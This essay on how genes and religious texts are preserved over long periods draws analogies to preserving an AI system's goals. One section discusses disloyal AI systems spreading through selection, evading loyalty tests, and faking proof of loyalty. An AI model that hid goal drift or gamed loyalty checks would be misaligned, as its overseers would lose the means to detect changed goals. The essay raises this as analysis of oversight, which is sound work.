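Damage to most of the messages that people want to keep wouldn't harm the carrier. A bacterium with a sonnet encoded in its DNA would grow just as well with half the words wrong. Histone H4 is a useful precedent for an AI-held goal only if the AI needs that goal to function, as a cell needs H4.

### The vitamin C gene

Most mammals make their own vitamin C from glucose, using an enzyme called GULO for the last step. Humans have only remnants of the gene for it. According to *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates*, monkeys, apes and humans have lost seven of the gene's 12 exons, the stretches that specify the protein. Their gene stopped working about 61 million years ago. The guinea pig gene stopped working separately, about 14 million years ago, and lacks two exons and part of a third. *Recent Loss of Vitamin C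 Biosynthesis Ability in Bats* reports that some bats, fishes and perching birds have also lost the ability to make vitamin C. According to the medical review *Vitamin C*, lemurs still have a working gene.

These animals still need the vitamin, and a person who gets none develops scurvy and can die. The usual explanation is that their ancestors ate plenty of it, so an animal with a broken gene did as well as one with a working gene. Selection protected the gene only while it affected how many young an animal left.

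The same cells copied the GULO gene and the H4 genes, with the same enzymes, for all of those 61 million years. The GULO protein has 440 amino acids, so 1,320 bases specify it. At the neutral rates used earlier for humans and owls, a stretch of that length would collect about 30 to 160 single-base changes in that time, besides any larger losses. H4 stayed almost unchanged, so copying accuracy can't explain the difference.

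### The error threshold

Even a useful message can be too long for selection to maintain. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Imagine molecules that copy themselves, each $L$ symbols long, with a probability $u$ of an error at each symbol. An intact molecule makes $s$ times as many copies as a damaged one. A copy is free of errors with probability $(1-u)^L$, or about $e^{-uL}$, so in each round the number of intact molecules, relative to the damaged ones, changes by a factor of at most $s\,e^{-uL}$. If this is below 1, they die out. Selection can therefore maintain the message only if

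$$L < \frac{\ln s}{u}.$$

Suppose that one symbol in a hundred is miscopied and that intact molecules make ten times as many copies as altered ones. Since $\ln 10$ is 2.3, selection can preserve a message of up to about 230 symbols. With 200 symbols, 13.5% of the copies are perfect, and ten times 13.5% is 1.35, so the intact version persists. With 300 symbols, only 5% are perfect, and the intact version's share halves every round despite its tenfold advantage.

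The length limit depends more on copying accuracy than on selective advantage, because it grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. Making intact molecules a thousand times as prolific instead of ten times would only triple the limit, to 690 symbols, whereas a tenfold cut in errors would raise it to 2,300. This was a puzzle for theories about the origin of life. *Hypercycle* explains that early molecules would have needed good copying enzymes to maintain a long sequence, but specifying those enzymes would already have required a long sequence.

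Eigen's simple formula assumes every change is harmful. *Phenotypic error threshold* extends it to cases where some changes do no harm. If 30% are harmless, the limit in the example rises from 230 symbols to about 330. But selection then preserves the molecule's function, while its exact sequence drifts among the many that work equally well.

For an arbitrary message, $s$ is 1, because damaged copies multiply as fast as intact ones. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so selection cannot maintain an arbitrary message of any length, however rare errors are. Digital copying makes $u$ so small that length hardly matters if intact copies have an advantage. With Finnveden's five copies and daily vote, an advantage of one part in a billion billion would in theory be enough to maintain a model with a trillion weights, but somebody would still have to supply that advantage.

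### Ultraconserved elements

One set of DNA sequences seems too well preserved for any use that biologists have found for it. In 2004, two research groups jointly reported 481 stretches of at least 200 bases that are identical in the reference genomes of humans, mice and rats. The human and rodent lineages separated about 80 million years ago. If neutral DNA has changed 0.5 times per base since then, the chance that 200 bases have not changed at all is

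$$e^{-0.5 \times 200} = e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

Even with three billion places in the genome for such a stretch to begin, the expected number is about $10^{-34}$.

Mutations do not seem to be unusually rare in ultraconserved stretches of the human genome. Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2021), in *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation*, point to evidence that rare variants are about as frequent there as in the rest of the genome, but common ones are scarce. So mutations arise at the normal rate and then fail to spread, as they would under purifying selection.

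Biologists therefore expected the elements to be vital. Most do not code for proteins, but many are enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch on a nearby gene in particular tissues. Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues removed four of them from mice, choosing enhancers close to genes whose loss causes obvious defects (*Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, 2007). The longest, at 731 bases, lies beside *Arx*, a gene without which male mice die soon after birth with small brains.

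All four kinds of mice lived and bred normally. "Those mice should have been dead," the geneticist Diane Dickel told Scientific American in *“Dark Matter” DNA Influences Brain Development*. Their growth, litter sizes and survival to 25 weeks matched those of ordinary mice, and 16 blood tests found only a few small differences. Two of about a hundred mice missing one particular element had a single kidney, but there were only 30 normal littermates for comparison, too few to show whether the deletion was responsible.

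*Dispensability of mammalian DNA* proposed that the mice were worse off in ways a laboratory would miss. Laboratory mice breathe filtered air, meet no predators, and get food and mates without competing for them. By some estimates, removing a whole gene has no measurable effect in up to 20% of cases. Small effects are also hard to measure. If litters average eight pups, with a standard deviation of 2.5, reliably detecting a 1% drop in litter size would take about 15,000 litters from each group. Yet selection can act on a drop of 0.1%.

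In *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development*, Dickel and colleagues (2018) deleted four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*, singly and in pairs. These mice also lived and bred, but closer examination showed damage. According to *Further Delineation of Duplications of ARX Locus Detected in Male Patients*, which summarises the results, losing one enhancer altered the density of certain brain cells, losing another changed the size and shape of the hippocampus (a region important for memory), and losing a third reduced body mass. Losing the first and third together did more harm than losing either alone.

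This explained why selection keeps the elements, but *The Paradox of Ultraconserved Enhancers* (Berkeley Lab, 2021) acknowledges that it did not explain why selection keeps them letter for letter. To find out, Snetkova and colleagues made 74 altered versions of 23 ultraconserved enhancers, changing 2%, 5% or 20% of the bases and picking those that seemed most likely to matter. They attached each version to a gene that stains tissue and put it into mouse embryos. Five people then graded the staining without knowing which version they were looking at.

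Nineteen of the 23 enhancers still worked normally in at least one altered version, and ten did so with 5% of their bases changed. This test could not detect slight effects, because it used about five embryos per version and graded the staining only as strong, weak or absent. When the team replaced the original enhancers in mice with altered ones, one version with 5% of its bases changed left the brain apparently normal, but another version of the same enhancer, with a different 5% changed, raised the density of one type of brain cell by 21%. This suggests that some bases matter a great deal, while others can change without visible effect.

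People also carry changes in these stretches. Chen reports in *Function elements in the mammalian genomes* that the researchers found healthy people with two changed copies for every variant they tested.

Perfect identity may be less remarkable than it looks. If selection removed 99% of changes, a 200-base stretch would collect one change on average, and 37% of such stretches would have none. If selection removed 95%, about 0.7% would have none, so a genome with tens of thousands of these stretches would contain hundreds of perfect ones. Enhancers are as common among very similar regions as among perfectly identical ones, so the 481 elements could be members of a much larger group that happened to collect no changes. Even so, removing 95% of changes across hundreds of neighbouring bases is very strict selection, and no known enhancer function requires it.

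Under a more radical hypothesis, these elements would be a precedent for preserving arbitrary messages. *Abnormal Dosage of Ultraconserved Elements Is Highly Disfavored in Healthy Cells* discusses the possibility that a cell brings together its two copies of an element and compares them. If a mismatch harmed the cell, selection would remove almost every new mutation, because the other copy would nearly always be unchanged. This would happen whatever the sequence was, much as LOCKSS compares libraries' copies of articles regardless of their content. Direct evidence for such a comparison in cells is lacking.

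The question is still open. *Ultraconserved Elements Mark Genes Involved in Multilayered Regulation and Human Development* (Fedorova, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elements are concentrated in genes that cells control in several ways at once, but describes their functions as "poorly understood". The mouse experiments support the view that selection keeps what is useful, though something can be useful enough to last 80 million years and still look useless in a laboratory.

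### Old parts in new wholes

The elements were also less stable in the past. *The Evolution of Ultraconserved Elements in Vertebrates* (Cummins, Watson and colleagues, 2024) used a looser definition, which gave 12,813 elements, and looked for them in about 200 species. On average, the human versions match those of other placental mammals at 98% of bases, those of birds and reptiles at 89%, and those of sharks and their relatives at about 74%. The sequences changed quickly in early vertebrates and very little later. Some began as retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that spread by inserting copies of themselves around the genome, and only later became useful to the animal.

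Preserving one part of an organism does not preserve the rest. Peas and cows have nearly the same histone H4 but are otherwise very different. An institution could likewise keep its founding text, or one component of its AI systems, while everything around it became unrecognisable.

A preserved gene can also acquire a new function. In ducks, a single gene makes a protein that acts as an enzyme, helping cells use sugar, and also fills the lens of the eye. The enzyme is far older than ducks, and it did not have to become a different protein to work in the lens. Lens cells only had to make a great deal of it. Something similar happened when fins evolved into legs. Fish have a counterpart of the enhancer that switches on a gene called *Sonic hedgehog* in a mouse's growing legs. Mice with the fish version in place of their own grow normal legs, while mice with the version from snakes, whose ancestors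 lost their legs, grow severely shortened limbs.

### A goal has no natural test

Running a power grid tests an AI system's competence, because the power goes out if the system can no longer balance supply and demand. But it doesn't test loyalty to a regime, since a system that had lost its loyalty could run the grid just as well. Operators who kept whichever systems ran the grid best would therefore do nothing to preserve loyalty.

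If loyalty puts systems at a disadvantage, competition selects against it. Loyal systems might spend resources guarding monuments or turn down profitable work that the founders disliked. If disloyal systems start as one in a million and multiply 1% faster in each round of copying, they become the majority after about 1,400 rounds. At one round a year, that is a very small part of a million years.

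The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people who choose which systems to copy can select for obedience, even in a fiercely competitive market, much as breeders select for tameness. But it agrees with Hendrycks that systems which reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

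A dominant institution could go further and punish deviation itself. In the example above, finding and replacing 1% of the disloyal systems in each round would be just enough to stop them from spreading, and replacing 10% would quickly reduce their numbers. The institution would in effect be setting $s$ in Eigen's formula. It could also store an original, which genes lack. A machine comparing a file with a trusted master copy can find a single wrong bit even if the error has no effect, so the institution could preserve a sonnet, a random string or a loyal AI's weights equally well.

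This reply is strong for symbols, which an institution would be much better placed to preserve than any gene. It is weaker for a system that learns, because learning is supposed to make the system differ from the original. The institution then has to test whether the goal has changed, and it can preserve only what its test measures. If one kind of disloyalty always passes the test, it keeps its 1% advantage and takes over in the same 1,400 rounds as it would without testing.

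Designers might instead make loyalty useful by having everything else depend on it, as thousands of proteins depend on the genetic code. If every machine in an economy worked only with systems that could prove their loyalty, disloyalty would be a severe disadvantage. But the machines would be enforcing only the proof, which a system could keep supplying after it had stopped being loyal.

Dominance lets an institution pursue a resource-intensive goal without being outcompeted, but it also removes the competitive penalty for neglecting its checks. If those checks found no deviation for ten thousand years, whoever ran them could let them lapse without immediate harm, just as primates with plenty of fruit could lose the gene for making vitamin C.

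## How accurately have religious texts been copied?

Religious communities have preserved hymns, laws and genealogies for thousands of years, including spellings that don't affect the meaning. They cared about the exact wording and trained people to check it. Enough old copies survive for scholars to measure how well this worked.

### Copying without checks

In an experiment that Matthew Spencer and colleagues published in 2004, volunteers copied 834 words of an English translation of *Parzival*, a medieval German poem. Some worked from other volunteers' handwritten copies. A later count found 217 altered words in about 20 copies, or one word in 77, excluding words that the copyists added or dropped. Volunteers in a similar French experiment altered only about one word in 300.

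Scribes of the past made mistakes at similar rates. *Mathematical Philology* (Cisne, Ziomkowski and Schwager, 2010) examines two manuscripts of a Latin poem by Lucretius. The poem has about 50,000 words, and the manuscripts differ in 2,095 places. Scholars conjecture that two or three copyings separate each manuscript from their last common ancestor, so about five scribes made these errors, averaging about 420 each, or one word in 120.

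The Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, has 304,805 letters, roughly as many as Lucretius's poem. Suppose that a very careful scribe makes only one error per 10,000 letters, and that 50 scribes in a row each copy the previous scribe's work without checking it. At one copying every 40 years, this would take 2,000 years. The expected number of errors is

$$\frac{304{,}805 \times 50}{10{,}000} \approx 1{,}524.$$

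The other rates, roughly converted from words to letters, give much worse results.

| Copyists | Errors in one copy of the Torah | Errors after 50 successive copies |
|---|---|---|
| *Parzival* volunteers | 900 | 46,000 |
| Scribes of Lucretius | 420 | 21,000 |
| French volunteers | 210 | 10,000 |
| Very careful scribe | 30 | 1,500 |

Scribes sometimes left out a whole line. The Ehrman Blog gives an example from the New Testament, where two successive lines in some manuscripts ended with "before the angels of God". After copying the first line, a scribe would look back at the page, see the same words at the end of the second, and continue from there, omitting the second line.

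Scribes' errors are not independent either, because scribes tend to replace rare words with common ones. Two scribes who never met can therefore make the same mistake. Cisne and colleagues looked at 756 places where the Lucretius manuscripts have different words that both make grammatical sense. In 72% of these places, a modern edition based on more evidence accepts the rarer word.

### The Hebrew Bible before there was a standard

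The oldest known copies of most books of the Hebrew Bible are among the Dead Sea Scrolls, which were found in caves near Qumran and date from about 250 BCE to 70 CE. Cohen, in *The Idea of the Sanctity of the Biblical Text*, describes several families of text among the scrolls. One is the ancestor of the Masoretic Text, the Hebrew Bible that Jews use today. Another resembles the Hebrew behind the Septuagint, an ancient Greek translation in which the book of Jeremiah is almost an eighth shorter than in the Masoretic Text. A third resembles the Samaritans' Torah, which differs from the Masoretic Torah in several thousand spellings.

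The Qumran community seems to have used all of them. Its scribes corrected their scrolls by their own judgement rather than against one master copy. Sometimes they wrote a second wording beside the first to keep both. Cohen concludes that they revered the message but did not believe that only one exact sequence of letters could convey it.

The most complete of these scrolls, the Great Isaiah Scroll, dates from about 125 BCE. By a common count, it differs from the medieval Masoretic Text in about 2,600 places, in a book of some 17,000 words. Most of the differences are in spelling, but some affect the wording. For example, the angels in chapter 6 call "holy" twice instead of three times. In chapter 40, the scribe skipped from the first "the flower fades" to the second, and somebody later added the missing words between the lines.

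The Great Isaiah Scroll belongs to a branch of the text that later scribes stopped copying, so its differences from the medieval text don't measure the errors of a thousand years of copying. Another Isaiah scroll from the same cave is much closer to the medieval text, so both versions already existed around the first century BCE.

The variety largely disappeared around the time the Romans destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE. Scrolls that Jewish rebels left in the Judaean desert in the 130s differ only slightly from the Masoretic Text. Cohen attributes the change partly to religious rivalry, since Christians had adopted the Septuagint and Samaritans had their own Torah. These versions differed by whole sentences, so they were easy to recognise and set aside. Most of the uniformity therefore came from choosing one version rather than from correcting errors.

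In a rabbinic story recounted in Bazak's *Nusach Ha-mikra*, the sages found three Torah scrolls in the Temple courtyard that differed in three ways. One scroll had *ma'on* ("dwelling place") where the other two had *me'ona*. One had an unusual word for "young men" where the others had the ordinary one. One had the word *hi* ("she" or "it") nine times and the others had it eleven times. Each time, the sages adopted the reading shared by two of the scrolls.

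Each scroll was outvoted on one reading, so all three became unfit for use, and the official text matched none of them. The story may be a legend. Even if it is true, the two scrolls that agreed in each vote could have contained the same error from a shared source, so the vote may not have recovered the original, but it did settle what later scribes had to copy.

### Letter counts and marginal notes

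The rules for copying a Torah scroll require a scribe to copy from a written model, not from memory, and to say each word aloud before writing it. One missing or extra letter makes the scroll unfit until someone corrects it. In HaSoferet's *Proofreading*, a working scribe explains that a checker must confirm that all 304,805 letters are present and correctly formed. According to another page by HaSoferet, proofreaders tend to see what they expect, so one person reads out each letter while another ticks it off. Jewschool adds that some people read the text backwards so that they can't anticipate the next word.

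From about the seventh to the tenth century, scholars called Masoretes built a more elaborate system. They counted letters, verses and unusual spellings, and wrote the results in the margins of model books. For example, a small letter *lamed* beside a word means the form occurs nowhere else. If a scribe wrote that form in another verse by mistake, a reader who knew the note could detect the error. Longer notes list the verses where a spelling occurs, which also helps the reader locate the mistake.

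Counting the letters of a text helps protect it only if people repeat the count. The Talmud reports that early scribes counted the letters of the Torah and found the middle one in Leviticus 11:42. In today's text the middle letter is in Leviticus 8:28, nearly 5,000 letters earlier. Either the early scribes had a different text or their count was wrong. When Babylonian rabbis discussed a recount, they admitted they no longer knew which words should have the longer spelling.

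A charred scroll from En-Gedi, near the Dead Sea, gives some evidence of accurate copying. It was too fragile to open, so a team led by the computer scientist Brent Seales scanned it with X-rays, unrolled the image digitally, and published the results in 2016. Radiocarbon dates the scroll to the third or fourth century CE, though its handwriting may be older. It contains the first two chapters of Leviticus, and every legible letter matches the medieval text. If scribes made one error per 10,000 letters, 20 unchecked copyings would introduce at most three or four errors into a passage this short, so the perfect match is good but not overwhelming evidence of careful copying.

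More copies survive from the Middle Ages, but they agree less consistently. The best Masoretic model books differ from one another in only a few hundred places across the Hebrew Bible's about 1.2 million letters. Most scribes in Germany, however, followed local versions. Cohen found that a Bible printed in Italy in 1488 from German manuscripts differs from the Masoretic models in tens of thousands of places, although its editors had assured readers that experts had checked it.

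The German scribes believed every letter was sacred, so they faithfully copied the books they had, without realising that these were not the standard text. Masoretic notes helped only a little. Often one person copied the text and another added the notes from a different source, correcting the spelling only where a note obviously conflicted with the word beside it. Few people in Germany had the training to use the notes properly.

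Printing standardized the text of the Hebrew Bible. An edition published in Venice in 1525 became the model for later Bibles, and printed handbooks gave scribes everywhere the same text to copy. Today's Torah scrolls differ in about nine of their 304,805 letters, mainly between Yemenite and other communities. One of these letters makes a verb plural instead of singular, and most of the rest affect only spelling. This close agreement owes a lot to the printing press, so the number of differences shouldn't be read as the error rate of scribes.

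Scribes preserved some features of the page less well than others. By tradition, nearly 2,000 of the Torah's letters have decorative strokes or unusual shapes. Under an old ruling that TheTorah quotes, people should bury a scroll with incorrect decorations, just as they should one with incorrect spelling. Yet relatively few scribes followed the tradition, and it has almost died out, according to *The Consequences of the Faulty Transmission of Sefer Tagin*. The manual that described the marks had also gathered errors as scribes copied it.

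### One master copy

Almost no modern scribe can write a whole scroll without an error, according to Ami Magazine, so accuracy depends on checking. *Scanning the word of the Lord* (Anzovin, 1992) cites an estimate that up to 85% of the scrolls written since the Second World War contained mistakes, while *Errors in Torah scrolls* (OzTorah, 2007) gives about 30%. Neither mentions a survey, so both figures are rough.

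If errors fall at random, 30% of scrolls being faulty corresponds to an average of 0.36 errors per scroll, and 85% corresponds to 1.9. These averages equal one error in 850,000 letters and one in 160,000. Both rates are at least 16 times lower than that of the very careful scribe in the earlier calculation. If each scroll were copied from the last, 50 copyings would still add between 18 and 95 errors. Scribes avoid this build-up by working from a printed model, so every new scroll is only one copying away from the master.

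When scribes copy from a shared master, an error in it reaches all of them. In about 2018 a scribe released a new model text, prepared on a computer, that became a bestseller among scribes. Hoffman (2024), in *Finally, the Truth About the Erroneous Newly Written Sifrei Torah*, reports that it contained about 31 known errors, because correcting one place on the computer had introduced mistakes in others. The maker had sold about 3,000 copies. Hoffman estimates that scribes had used them to write 6,000 to 12,000 scrolls, or more, but this is a guess based on how fast a scribe works.

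Several of the errors were in the paragraph breaks, which a computer check for missing or extra letters would not detect. No inspection of the scroll could reveal two others. Hebrew uses the same word for "God" and for "judges" or "gods", and a scribe must say a special formula before writing it as God's name. The model wrongly marked two places as needing the formula, so the scribe wrote the correct letters there with the wrong intention.

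Some proofreaders may also have used the faulty model to "correct" good scrolls. People could fix the errors because older models still existed, and a leading rabbi told scribes to go back to one of them. Hoffman (2024), in *Eida Chareidis and BaDaTZ Yerushalayim Issues Ban on the New SIfrei Torah*, gives owners 27 signs for recognising an affected scroll.

Computers now check most new scrolls against a stored text, but some errors still get through. Paltiel's *Advanced Computer System Prevents Painful Errors*, an article promoting one such service, describes a scroll in a prominent New York synagogue that contained a mistake even after two human and two computer checks. Many programs flag thousands of correct letters, and a tired scribe reviewing the flags can dismiss a real error.

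### Reciting the Vedas

The Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, show that exact copying does not require writing. Priests composed the hymns of the Rigveda, the earliest Veda, between about 1500 and 1000 BCE, and their successors passed on its roughly 10,000 verses by memory. The surviving manuscripts are less than a thousand years old, and reciters have traditionally considered them inferior to a trained memory.

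Students learn the hymns both as connected speech and word by word. Advanced students then learn to recite them in patterns that repeat and reverse the words. For a line of three words, *a*, *b* and *c*, the main patterns are as follows.

| Pattern | Order of recitation | Times a word in the middle of a long line occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Krama | ab, bc | 2 |
| Jata | ab ba ab, bc cb bc | 6 |
| Ghana | ab ba abc cba abc, bc cb bc | 13 |

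If a reciter forgets *b* in krama, the chain breaks, because *b* has to end the first pair and begin the second. If the reciter replaces *b* with a similar word in one place, it won't match the correct word a moment later. A teacher or another reciter who knows the pattern can hear either mistake at once. In ghana, a substitution would go unnoticed only if the reciter made it in all 13 places where *b* occurs. Sanskrit words also change their sounds according to their neighbours, so a student who recites them in reverse order has to know each word, not just the tune of the line.

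Like other codes, these patterns can't catch an error that was there before the text was encoded. A student who learned the wrong word for *b* could put it in all 13 places and recite a consistent pattern. Only someone who had learned the right word could notice the mistake, so the method also needs teachers who agree with one another.

There is strong evidence that the Rigveda has been passed down accurately. Reciters and manuscripts from distant parts of India agree on it almost syllable for syllable, and the Sanskrit scholar Michael Witzel has compared it to a tape recording. This agreement could mean only that everyone preserved the same late edition, but there is also evidence from outside India. The hymns have a pitch accent that ordinary Sanskrit later lost. In the 1870s the Danish linguist Karl Verner showed that its position explained a puzzling difference between consonants in Germanic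 languages. German has a *d* in *Bruder* ("brother") but a *t* in *Vater* ("father"), and the Vedic words have the accent on the first syllable of "brother" and the second of "father". Indian priests knew nothing of German, so they could not have adjusted the accents to fit. They had preserved a feature of the common ancestor of Sanskrit and German.

But the patterns could only protect the text as it stood when reciters adopted them, probably some centuries after the hymns were composed. The metre shows that some sounds had already changed by then. The word for "you", for example, is *tvam* in the received text, but many lines scan only if it has two syllables, as *tuvam*.

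Judging Vedic transmission by the Rigveda also leaves out traditions that were lost or badly copied. In the second century BCE, the grammarian Patanjali counted 21 schools that transmitted the Rigveda, and the complete text in general use today comes from one of them. In Kashmir, the accented recitation of one version of another Veda, the Atharvaveda, died out. The scholars who first studied that version had a single Kashmiri manuscript so full of errors that much of it made no sense.

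### An official Qur'an

According to Islamic tradition, the caliph Uthman had a committee prepare a standard text of the Qur'an in about 650, less than 20 years after Muhammad's death. He sent copies to the main cities and ordered people to burn other versions.

The surviving manuscripts support the tradition that the Qur'an was copied from a single written source. *"The Grace of God" as Evidence for a Written Uthmanic Archetype* (van Putten, 2019) examines a phrase that Arabic scribes could spell in two ways. In 14 early manuscripts, the same spelling almost always appears in the same verse. Independent scribes writing from memory would be very unlikely to agree on this, so the manuscripts must go back to one written copy. Medieval Muslim scholars listed about 40 small differences between the copies that Uthman is said to have sent out, and the early manuscripts broadly match their lists.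 Forty differences is very few for a text slightly longer than the Torah.

Almost all direct evidence of earlier versions of the Quran is gone. The main exception is a manuscript that workers found in the Great Mosque of Sanaa, in Yemen, in 1972. It is a palimpsest, a parchment on which someone washed off the first text and wrote another over it. The upper text is the standard one. The lower text, which researchers can read under ultraviolet light and X-rays, has the chapters in a different order and many small differences in wording. In one verse, where the standard text tells pilgrims not to shave their heads, the lower text says only not to shave. One laboratory estimated a 95% chance that the parchment dates from between 578 and 669, though other laboratories got different results for some leaves.

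These differences are mostly minor, and the palimpsest doesn't reveal a radically different Qur'an. But it is only one partly legible manuscript, and nobody can tell how typical it was of the copies that people burned.

Uthman's text left some words open to more than one reading, because early Arabic writing left out most vowels and often the dots that distinguish one consonant from another. In the first chapter, for example, the same letters can describe God as "master" or "king" of the Day of Judgement. Teachers passed on different readings, and in the tenth century the scholar Ibn Mujahid chose seven as authoritative. Officials in Baghdad had a rival of his flogged for reciting wordings that departed from Uthman's text. Scholars later accepted three more readings. Today most printed Qur'ans follow one of the ten, largely because an edition published in Cairo in 1924 used it, but a different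 one is still common in North and West Africa.

### An open New Testament

For centuries, Christians copied the books of the New Testament wherever they needed them, and no authority controlled the copying. About 5,700 Greek manuscripts survive, many of them fragments. The New Testament has about 138,000 words, and Peter Gurry (2016) estimated that these manuscripts contain about half a million different readings, not counting spelling differences.

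This number depends as much on how many manuscripts survive as on how careless the scribes were, since every surviving copy adds its own mistakes. Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, studied 4,200 readings that each occur in only one manuscript and are therefore probably the work of its scribe. Only eight of them improved the sense. Wilson concludes that the great majority of scribes were trying to preserve the text rather than rewrite it.

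Comparing many manuscripts helps scholars find and correct changes to a text. The last 12 verses of Mark's gospel are missing from the two oldest complete copies, from the fourth century, and most scholars think that someone added them later. If a fourth-century emperor had imposed a version with those verses and burned all other copies, scholars might never have suspected an addition.

Counting manuscripts is a poor way to choose between readings, because most manuscripts are late and related to one another. A thousand copies of one faulty manuscript provide only one piece of evidence. Editors therefore try to reconstruct the manuscripts' family tree from the errors they share, much as biologists use shared mutations. The methods are similar enough that the same software can be used for both. Pursuit's *Scientific tools are tracing the evolution of ancient biblical manuscripts* reports that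 the biologist Robert O'Hara used biological software to reproduce in five minutes a tree that had taken the textual scholar Peter Robinson months to work out by hand.

*Testing stemmata against the evidence* (Jurczak, 2026) shows how often such trees remain uncertain. Shared readings can show which manuscripts belong together, but deciding which end of the tree is older requires judging which readings are errors. Jurczak checked the first division in the editors' trees for 14 medieval texts against the readings the editors had recorded. The readings supported four divisions, contradicted four and were inconclusive for the other six. The best methods scored only about 80% on a Finnish text whose true tree was known because volunteers had copied it for a test.

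The Qur'an and the New Testament suggest a trade-off between keeping a text uniform and being able to find errors in it. A central authority that destroys rival copies, as Uthman did, makes the text uniform quickly, but if it chose the wrong wording, it has destroyed the evidence. Open copying lets errors multiply but preserves the copies needed to find them. An institution that wanted to preserve an AI's goal could enforce one standard version and lock old versions away for comparison.

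### What disappeared

The most exact of these traditions combined many copies or reciters with trained checkers and an authority that set the standard text. They have preserved the Qur'an for almost 1,400 years, the Masoretic Torah for about 1,900 and the Rigveda for perhaps 2,500 to 3,000. Copying alone did not preserve the New Testament or Lucretius as exactly. Scholars know all these texts because they survived, so judging how reliable the methods are also depends on how many texts were lost.

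Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated the losses among medieval tales of heroes and knights in six European languages, using a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many works survive in only one copy, then probably many others survive in none. With $f_1$ works known from one copy and $f_2$ from two, the number lost is at least about

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

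For example, 40 works surviving in one copy and 20 in two would imply at least 40 lost works. By this method, about 68% of the tales survive in some form, but only about 9% of the manuscripts do. The survival rate for tales ranges from about 38% in English to 81% in Irish.

For the French tales, the method gave upper limits on survival of 53.5% for works and 5.4% for manuscripts. *On the transmission of texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2026) studied the same tales by simulating 250 years in which manuscripts were copied and lost, followed by 250 in which they were only lost. In the versions of the simulation that best matched the surviving books, between 42% and 66% of works survived, and between 1.4% and 4.4% of manuscripts. About 1% of manuscripts disappeared each year, a half-life of 50 to 77 years. (The paper prints 22 to 33 years, apparently because it used the wrong kind of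 logarithm.) A work was in most danger soon after it was written, when few copies existed. These were popular stories, not scripture, so a sacred text would probably have survived better.

In 1232 Mongol invaders burned the wooden blocks from which Koreans printed the Buddhist canon. Korea then carved a new set, and its 81,258 blocks are still at Haeinsa, a temple in the south. Before the carving, a monk named Sugi led a team that compared Korean, Chinese and Khitan editions and recorded the corrections. Every print from a block has the same text, so later printers could not add errors. Popular accounts claim that the 52 million characters contain no mistakes, which is hard to believe. The blocks also survived partly by luck, since a pilot reportedly refused an order to bomb the temple during the Korean War.

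Most of the Avesta, the Zoroastrian scripture, has been lost, although priests memorised it and the Sasanian kings of Persia sponsored an official collection of 21 books in an alphabet designed to record its exact pronunciation. Arab armies conquered the empire in the seventh century, and most Persians gradually converted to Islam. Only about a quarter of the collection survives, including just one complete book. Most of what remains is the part that priests went on reciting in their rituals. The official collection had depended on the Sasanian state and lost its protection when that state fell.

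## Can a text stay the same while its meaning changes?

The reciters of the Rigveda preserved its sounds almost syllable for syllable, but they preserved its meaning less well. By about the fifth century BCE, so many of its words had become obscure that the Indian scholar Yaska wrote a book to explain them. He also recorded, and rejected, the opinion of a critic named Kautsa that the hymns had no meaning. Students could recite the obscure words forwards and backwards without understanding them, because the recitation patterns checked only the sounds.

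### One Bible on both sides of a dispute

Before the American Civil War, supporters and opponents of slavery mostly read the same English Bible, the King James Version of 1611. In 1841 the Virginia minister Thornton Stringfellow argued that God had approved of slavery, partly on the basis of a law in Leviticus that let the Israelites buy slaves from neighbouring peoples. The abolitionist Theodore Weld had already argued the opposite in *The Bible Against Slavery* (1837), citing a law in Exodus that sets the death penalty for anyone who steals a man and sells him.

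Abolitionists and defenders of slavery both cited the apostle Paul's short letter to Philemon. Paul was sending a man named Onesimus back to Philemon, his master, and asked Philemon to receive him "not now as a servant, but above a servant, a brother beloved". Defenders of slavery pointed out that Paul had returned a runaway, and abolitionists replied that nobody can own a brother.

The Methodist and Baptist churches split over slavery in 1844 and 1845, largely along the line between free and slave states. This suggests that people's interests and surroundings strongly influenced how they read the Bible. More accurate copying would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides did not dispute the Bible's wording.

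### The ban on interest

The Hebrew Bible forbids Israelites to charge one another interest, and Luke's gospel tells people to lend "hoping for nothing again". The medieval church read these passages as banning all interest. In 1179 a church council denied notorious moneylenders communion and Christian burial. Another council, in 1311–12, ruled that anyone who stubbornly insisted that charging interest was not a sin should be punished as a heretic.

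Theologians did let lenders claim compensation for losses that a loan had caused them. Later, many also let lenders claim the profit they could have made by using the money elsewhere. As trade grew, more lenders had another profitable use for their money, so this exception came to cover much ordinary business. The Protestant reformer John Calvin argued in the sixteenth century that the biblical laws did not forbid moderate interest on business loans. Rome told priests in 1830 not to trouble people who charged the legal rate, and the Catholic legal code of 1917 expressly allowed charging it.

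The biblical passages on usury stayed the same, but the word itself changed meaning for English readers. In 1611 "usury" could mean any interest, whereas today it means excessive interest, so a modern reader of the King James Version finds a milder rule.

It is hard to say whether this was drift. Defenders of the change argue that the rule was always meant to protect people in need, and that lending to a desperate farmer is different from financing a merchant's ship. Critics can answer that lenders wanted the rule gone and found clever people to argue around it. Both accounts fit the record fairly well, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the rule. An institution checking for drift in how people read its founding text would face the same problem, because it would have to know what the founders would have thought of things they had never seen.

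### Instructions with nobody to follow them

The temple at Edfu in Egypt, finished in 57 BCE, has rules carved on its walls that forbid its priests to enter while impure or to tell lies inside. The carvings are still sharp, but the cult died out as Egypt became Christian. The last hieroglyphic inscription with a known date was carved at another temple, Philae, on 24 August 394. People soon lost the ability to read the script, and scholars did not recover it for about 1,400 years.

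Scholars recovered the meaning of Egyptian hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree of 196 BCE in two Egyptian scripts and in Greek. Jean-François Champollion, who announced the breakthrough in 1822, also knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian that survived in Christian worship. The decree orders priests to attend to the king's statues three times a day and to celebrate his birthday every month. Anyone can now read these orders in translation, but nobody is motivated to follow them.

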